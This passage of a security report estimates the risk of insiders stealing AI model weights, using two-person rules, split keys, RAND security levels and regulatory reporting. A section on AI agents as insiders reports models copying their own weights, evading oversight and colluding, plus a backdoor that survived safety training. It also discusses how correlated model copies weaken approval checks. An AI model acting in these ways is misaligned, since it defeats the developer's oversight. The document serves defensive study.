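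A split key enforces a similar rule through mathematics. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into shares so that any chosen number of them can recover it. Suppose the secret is 7 and two people must cooperate to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

and gives one point on it to each of three people: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Someone with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the scheme uses a curve that three points determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the secret.

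A scheme with three shares, any two of which are enough, also protects against accidents, because the weights remain accessible if one person loses a share. But it gives a thief who holds one share more potential accomplices, since either of the other two holders would be enough.

If a system combines the shares of a split key on an ordinary computer, the complete key exists there, and whoever controls that computer might copy it. Hardware that prevents a key from being extracted can also require several approvals before using it. Decrypted weights on a running server still need separate protection.

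An administrator of these controls who can add an approver, reset a colleague's login or reduce the number of required approvals from two to one can defeat the rule alone. Suppose three administrators have this power, and each has the same 0.1% chance of turning malicious within ten years. The chance that at least one does is 0.3%, more than twice the 0.12% chance that two of the 50 people who follow the rule turn independently.

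Any change to the approval rule should therefore need approval from at least as many people as an export does, and none of them should be able to waive that requirement, even for emergency access or recovery from backups. The developer should also test whether one administrator can get around the rule. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong monitoring of the people who know most about how an organisation protects itself from insiders.

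### AI agents as insiders

Some insiders may be AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software and other tools. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders. It points out that most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model that can read the same files. The argument applies equally to an AI developer whose agents can read weights, approve requests or review alarms.

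Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights, gain extra access or avoid oversight. They caution that models that do this in tests designed to provoke it may not do so in ordinary use. AI agents also make mistakes, and outsiders may manipulate them. Martin and Mercer mention hidden instructions and corrupted training data as ways to turn an AI system against the organisation that uses it.

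In July 2026, during a security evaluation, a large group of AI agents worked together to attack an outside company's systems. Evaluators should therefore include collusion between agents in their scenarios, although one incident is too little to estimate how often agents collude.

Copies of one model may act alike because they share the same weights. Suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance of wrongly approving a disguised request. Two independent approvers with the same error rate would both fail once in a million requests. Two copies that fail on the same requests would both fail once in a thousand, so the second would add no protection. Real copies probably fall between these cases, because they may receive different information and their outputs can vary at random. If the second copy wrongly approves half the requests that the first wrongly approves, both fail once in 2,000 requests, which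 is 500 times as often as independent approvers.

Similar behaviour also changes the number of insiders involved in an incident. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 0.1% chance of turning against it. If they turn independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, but rarely more than a few. If they all respond in the same way, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 turn, and otherwise none do. The expected number is one in both cases, but a two-person rule is much less effective against 1,000 copies than against a few. The developer should therefore count all copies of a model as one insider when it requires approvals.

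The recruitment figures for people do not apply to copies either. A copy that already shares the first agent's aim may need no persuading and have no reason to report it. If each copy approached has a 0.9 chance of joining and a 0.05 chance of reporting, the first agent recruits one before being reported about 95% of the time. But the developer can record every message between its agents, which it could hardly do for conversations between employees. An independent review of those messages could reveal an approach that neither agent reports.

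A human or a different model is a safer approver than a second copy of the same model. Two different models may still share weaknesses if their training data or methods were similar, so the developer should test how often both fail on the same request. The developer should also prevent agents from changing the approval rules or the logs of their actions.

Developers can test agents far more often than they can test employees. If an agent rejects 10,000 different staged requests without an error, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at 0.03%. That bound holds only for similar requests and only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date, and some of the deceptive behaviour remained after they tried to remove it. Tests run before that date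 could have missed the problem, however many requests they included.

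## One estimate from all the parts, and how it compares with published security standards

No published study appears to have applied the nuclear methods for insider threats to model weights. The nearest calculation, by Brown and colleagues, covers network intruders rather than insiders on the premises. RAND has studied seven American systems of security rules, including those for the nuclear industry, but it was looking for ways to govern AI security.

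The estimate below is therefore an illustration. It combines invented inputs from the earlier examples to show how the parts fit together and which matter most. Its percentages do not describe any real developer.

### The combined estimate

Suppose that 50 people can take the weights and that each makes 0.0001 attempts a year, which gives a 4.9% chance of at least one attempt in ten years. The developer detects 44% of attempts in time to stop a usable copy from leaving, so the other 56% succeed. If one insider can complete the theft alone, the chance of losing a copy within ten years is

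4.9% × 0.56 = 2.7%.

A two-person rule lowers this figure, but the size of the reduction depends on how the second person becomes involved. If a thief has a 20% chance of recruiting a colleague before anyone reports the plot, the chance of losing a copy is

4.9% × 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.55%.

If theft requires two people who become malicious independently, the chance that the 50 people include such a pair is 0.12%, and the chance that a copy of the weights is stolen is about 0.07%.

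Thieves can also get past the rule by deceiving an honest approver or coercing two people. The table uses the earlier invented figures: approvers wrongly accept 40% of well-disguised requests, and there is a 0.5% chance over ten years that a gang or state coerces a suitable pair.

| How the theft happens | Chance of losing a copy in ten years |
|---|---|
| One insider acts alone, with no two-person rule | 2.7% |
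| One insider deceives an approver | 1.1% |
| One insider recruits a colleague | 0.55% |
| A gang or state coerces two people | 0.28% |
| Two insiders turn independently | 0.07% |

A well-informed thief would choose deception over recruitment because deception works twice as often. With coercion added, the risk under the two-person rule is about 1.4%, or 20 times the figure for insiders who turn independently. On these inputs the rule roughly halves the risk, compared with a reduction by a factor of about 41 in the model where insiders turn independently.

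The table also assumes that an accomplice does not affect detection. If the recruited colleague reviews the later alarms, timely detection falls from 44% to 20%, and the risk from recruitment rises from 0.55% to 0.78%.

Recruitment by states could matter more than any of this. If we add the 0.02 state-backed attempts a year from the earlier example, the risk from a lone insider rises from 2.7% to about 12%.

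### Which inputs matter most

Nobody has measured the attempt rate, so the next table varies it a hundredfold and keeps everything else the same.

| Attempts per person per year | One insider is enough | One recruits another | Two turn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.28% | 0.06% | 0.0007% |
| 0.0001 | 2.7% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | 22% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Across the range of attempt rates, the risk from a lone insider changes about 80-fold. The risk from two people who turn independently changes about 7,000-fold because, when thieves are rare, a tenfold rise in each person's chance of turning makes a pair about 100 times as likely. So an assessor who relies on the independent model needs to know the attempt rate much more precisely than one who assumes recruitment. At the highest rate, the independent model gives a higher risk than the recruitment model because it includes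 pairs who would never discover each other.

The other inputs have less effect. Raising the chance of timely detection from 20% to 80% cuts the risk from a lone insider by a factor of four, from 3.9% to 1.0%. In the earlier examples, recruitment succeeded between 6% and 80% of the time. Across that range, the risk from a recruited pair varies by a factor of about 14, from 0.16% to 2.2%.

A developer can still compare many controls without knowing the attempt rate. In the three-step theft, reviewing outgoing traffic before the data leaves instead of the next morning raised timely detection from 44% to 72%. This halves the risk at every attempt rate in the table.

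The rate matters when the developer decides how much to spend. If a theft would cost $1 billion, another invented figure, halving the risk from a lone insider saves an expected $1.4 million over ten years at the lowest rate, $14 million at the middle rate and $110 million at the highest. A control that does this for $20 million is worth buying only if the rate is well above 0.0001.

### Experts, simulations and staged thefts

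An assessor can ask specialists to estimate inputs that nobody has measured. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did this for a cyberattack in which criminals use AI against a large company. The scenario had six steps, from the existence of an attacker to the economic damage. For the malware step, the specialists estimated the chance of success assuming the attacker had already completed the earlier steps.

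The same wording would improve an estimate for weight theft. An expert asked how likely the developer is to notice a transfer, given that nobody noticed the copying, has to consider whether the weakness that hid the copying would also hide the transfer.

Experts should give a range as well as a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for the lowest and highest plausible success rates before the final probability. This order probably helps, because people who name one figure first tend to stay close to it.

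*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns of a similar problem with expert reviewers, who may move their own estimates towards a finished model's numbers once they see them. An assessor should therefore collect each expert's attempt rate before mentioning 0.0001 to anyone. The study also recognises that partial success or failure at one step can change the chances at the next, but it leaves modelling this dependence to future work.

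Experts will disagree, and the method of combining their answers can change the result. Suppose three experts propose the three attempt rates in the table. Taking the middle rate gives a 2.7% risk from a lone insider, but averaging the three risks gives about 8%. If the experts are equally credible, the average is better for spending decisions because it accounts for the chance that the most pessimistic one is right.

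A simulation extends this to a range of values. The assessor draws an attempt rate and a detection probability at random, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times. In an invented example, the attempt rate lies between 0.00001 and 0.001 and is as likely to be below 0.0001 as above it, while the probability of timely detection lies anywhere from 20% to 70%. The median risk from a lone insider is then about 2.6% and the average is 5.2%. About 90% of the results fall between 0.3% and 19%.

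Reporting only the median would hide the chance of a much higher risk. The simulation cannot correct its input ranges, so if the true attempt rate is 0.01, running more repetitions will not reveal it.

A developer can replace the guess about timely detection with evidence by staging thefts. If it stages 50 complete thefts and stops 22 in time, the observed rate is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 59%. The risk from a lone insider then lies between 2.0% and 3.4% at the middle attempt rate. Fifty tests are enough to make detection a minor source of uncertainty for the kind of theft tested, compared with the attempt rate, which still leaves an 80-fold range.

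### When the thief adapts

If the developer guards one route, thieves may use another or give up, so a detection rate measured before the change may be wrong afterwards. Some critics conclude that theft has no fixed probability.

Game theory is the usual way to model opponents who react to each other. But Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) object in *Insider threat modeling* that its standard methods assume each side knows more about the other than it really does. A developer does not know what an insider wants or believes, and the insider does not know exactly how the developer weighs its losses.

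They use adversarial risk analysis instead, which solves the problem for the defender alone and treats the insider's choice as uncertain. For each possible defence d, the defender calculates

expected value of d = Σ p(a | d) × [Σ p(s | d, a) × u(d, a, s)].

Here a is an action the insider might take, s is an outcome and u is the value the defender places on it. The inner sum covers the outcomes of one action, and the outer sum covers the actions. The defender chooses the defence with the highest expected value.

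The difficult part is p(a | d), the probability that the insider takes a particular action against a particular defence. The defender can estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw at random the aims and beliefs of one possible insider.
2. Find the action that would suit that insider best, including doing nothing.
3. Repeat this for thousands of possible insiders.
4. Use the share of insiders who choose each action as its probability.

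The defender can simulate insiders who differ in how well they reason. Some can choose without any strategy, and others can think only a few moves ahead.

Joshi and colleagues built two models in which an organisation sets up its defences, the insider acts and the organisation then responds. The first accounts for whether the organisation has identified the insider, because an unidentified insider can strike again. The second adds the organisation's culture and the possibility that the defences prevent the attack. They worked through a numerical example about data security to show how an organisation would use both.

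An invented example of weight theft shows why it matters whether thieves adapt to a defence. Defence X catches 87% of thieves who use the network and 30% of those who carry out a storage device. Defence Y catches 60% on either route. If thieves always split evenly between the routes, about 42% succeed against X and 40% against Y, so the defences look about equally good. If thieves instead choose the route where they are less likely to be caught, 70% succeed against X and still 40% against Y.

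Now suppose that would-be thieves know how well the developer guards each route. Each thief will attempt a theft only if the chance of success is at least some minimum, which is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%.

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of success for a thief | 70% | 40% |
| Would-be thieves who try | 70% | 40% |
| Would-be thieves who succeed | 49% | 16% |

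Defence Y is now three times as good as X. The exact ratio depends on a guess about what deters thieves, but the ranking is more reliable, because even if nothing deters them, 70% succeed against X and 40% against Y.

Adversarial risk analysis therefore only partly answers the objection. It gives a separate probability for each defence, so the developer can compare them, but the developer still has to guess how insiders think. The 44% in the combined estimate is valid only if it describes the thief's best route against the current defences, and the developer should recalculate it whenever those defences change.

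Joshi and colleagues also point out that security measures can make employees feel distrusted, so that they ignore the rules or work around them. This could cancel the benefit of a new control. Suppose intrusive monitoring raises timely detection from 44% to 60%, which lowers the share of attempts that succeed from 56% to 40%. If the resentment it causes also increases attempts by 40%, the number of successful thefts stays the same.

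### RAND's five security levels

Published standards mostly describe the attackers a developer should be able to stop and the measures it should take. They do not set an acceptable probability of theft. The best-known scale comes from a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the researchers identified 38 ways of attacking model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers.

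| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The definition of SL3 names insiders, but a state can also recruit or coerce an employee as part of an operation at SL4 or SL5. A developer that reaches SL3 may therefore be able to stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone but be unprepared for an engineer trained by an intelligence service.

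The combined estimate of 2.7% depends heavily on how often insiders attempt theft, while a security level describes how well a developer would stop an attempt. If "probably" means more than half the time, a developer that stops only 44% of lone insiders falls short of SL3, even if no employee ever tries to steal the weights.

With a two-person rule, a thief in the example who recruits a colleague succeeds in 11% of attempts (0.2 × 0.56), and one who deceives an approver succeeds in 22%. The developer would then stop at least 78% of thieves who use either method. That would meet the loose definition of "probably", but RAND's levels also require many specific measures against other attackers.

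Developers may not yet have all the basic measures in place. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND rules out laptops from SL2 upwards. An estimate based on 50 people and well-monitored servers would not apply to a company that allowed weights on laptops, because this would create extra copies and routes for theft that the monitoring might miss.

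### Staff controls in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard is the most detailed public attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can afford to recruit insiders, so the draft has to protect against people who pass ordinary checks.

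The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Additional obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Acknowledging the two-person rules and giving notice of travel |
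| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview candidates and their references. The company repeats the screening at intervals that shorten from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, and whenever continuous monitoring raises a concern.

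At least one repeat screening would have fallen within the 19 months in which Google missed Ding's uploads. It would have helped only if it had uncovered his undeclared links to Chinese companies.

Physical access is stricter. The network that handles protected models must be inside specially built secure areas, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone who is not SenL-5 staff, including a SenL-4 employee or a visiting technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything the visitor does. This would make it harder for a data-centre technician to attach a device to a server unseen, provided the escort understood what the technician was doing.

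Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. This restricts whom a thief can usefully recruit. In the earlier recruitment model, each person approached has a 5% chance of joining and a 20% chance of reporting the plot. If only five of the 50 people are custodians, a thief who is not one of them can make at most five useful approaches. The chance of recruiting a custodian is

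0.2 × (1 − 0.75^5) = 15%,

compared with 20% when the thief can ask anyone. The requirement helps, but most of the protection still has to come from colleagues who refuse and report the request.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to resist the most capable states, and list this as an open question. The task force is considering two approaches. In one, a formal partnership, government investigators would vet the staff with the most sensitive access. In the other, developers would run the five-level system themselves, ideally with some information from the government.

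*AI Security Priorities* also says that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient. It recommends something closer to a government clearance, which examines a person's whole life for signs of unreliability or vulnerability to foreign intelligence services. It warns of deceptive applications for remote jobs as well. The attempt rate for existing employees does not capture this threat well, because someone who joins in order to steal is a likely thief from the first day.

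Better vetting would lower the attempt rate, but nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier invented example, the background check prevented at most 40% of attempts, which would reduce the lone-insider risk from 2.7% to 1.6% at best.

The draft also treats misaligned AI models that try to steal their own weights as an insider threat, but leaves specific measures against them to a later version. Defences against such models overlap heavily with defences against states, because a limit on outgoing data works whether a person or a model is sending it. But rules about interviews and second jobs have no obvious equivalent for a model.

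Developers are unlikely to reach SL5 quickly. The task force wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come only after AI systems can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 and automated researchers could arrive very close together even if the task force meets its target.

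Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the draft's contributors, which shows some interest from the industry. But the draft says that naming them does not mean they endorse all of its contents, and it does not commit their employers to anything.

### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which insiders its security standard excludes. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 covered criminal groups, corporate spies and "internal employees". But the company promised to control only basic insider risk, which it defined as risk from people without persistent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

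The 50 people in the example can all reach the weights, so the exclusion would put most or all of them outside Anthropic's definition of basic insider risk. The commitment mainly covers employees who would first have to gain unauthorized access, so a developer could meet such a standard in full without changing the combined risk of 2.7%.

Anthropic issued a rewritten policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of what the company considered feasible at the time than of its current position. A company that excludes the most difficult insiders from its policy has not promised to stop them, but it may still have defences against them.

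OpenAI's wording is broader but less precise. Its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, says that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This covers all insiders but gives no way to tell whether the safeguards are robust enough.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. RAND names insiders only at SL3, so following the recommendation for weapons-related models would not by itself require the protection RAND designed against insiders.

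Other companies promise less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others had made no public commitment on security.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. These scores measure what the companies put in writing, so a developer with good but undocumented security could score badly.

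Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, a developer should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then has to set paired thresholds, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. These safeguards include measures against theft, which Stelling and colleagues call containment measures.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the 2.7% estimate exceeds a company's own limit.

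A measurable limit can be simple. For example, a developer could decide that the chance of losing a dangerous model to an insider must stay below 0.05% a year. In the combined estimate, the chance of an attempt is about 0.5% a year and 56% of attempts succeed, so the risk is about 0.28% a year, more than five times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to stop 90% of attempts, or 99% if insiders attempt theft ten times as often as assumed.

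A limit on total risk is hard to enforce while nobody knows how often insiders try to steal weights. A limit on the share of staged thefts that succeed would be easier to check, because the developer can measure that share directly.

### Confidential reports to regulators

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposed in April 2026 that developers tell regulators more about insiders than they tell the public. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, including those not yet released. It treats misbehaviour by AI systems as one threat and theft, misuse or sabotage by insiders as another. Developers would provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity for each.

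For insiders, the evidence on means covers what someone could do with the model that they could not do with public models. As evidence on motive, developers would describe their vetting and provide records of security violations and statistics from their insider-risk programmes. The evidence on opportunity would include the number of people with each level of access, the monitoring in place and the defences against manipulation of staff.

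Most of these items correspond to inputs in the estimate. The number of people with access gives N, and the records of violations provide some evidence about the attempt rate. A description of the monitoring provides much less evidence about timely detection, because it does not show how often the monitoring works. A regulator should also ask how many staged thefts the developer ran, how many it stopped and how long each response took.

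The proposal would put the information about insiders in a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences could help a thief. The public would have to rely on regulators to judge whether the defences are adequate. Publishing broad results, such as whether an independent tester managed to steal a harmless file, could provide some accountability without revealing how the tester attempted the theft.

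The proposed reports are meant to satisfy three sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act contains substantially the same text. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that try to remove their own weights, and to describe their security measures to the European AI Office. All three leave developers considerable freedom over what to include. The proposal acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current practice.

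Regulators could also combine the reports from several companies. For one developer with 50 perfectly monitored people, ten years without an attempt gave an upper bound of 0.006 attempts per person per year. Combining ten such records would lower the bound to 0.0006. That is still six times the illustrative rate, but it would rule out the highest rate in the table, which no single company's record could do.
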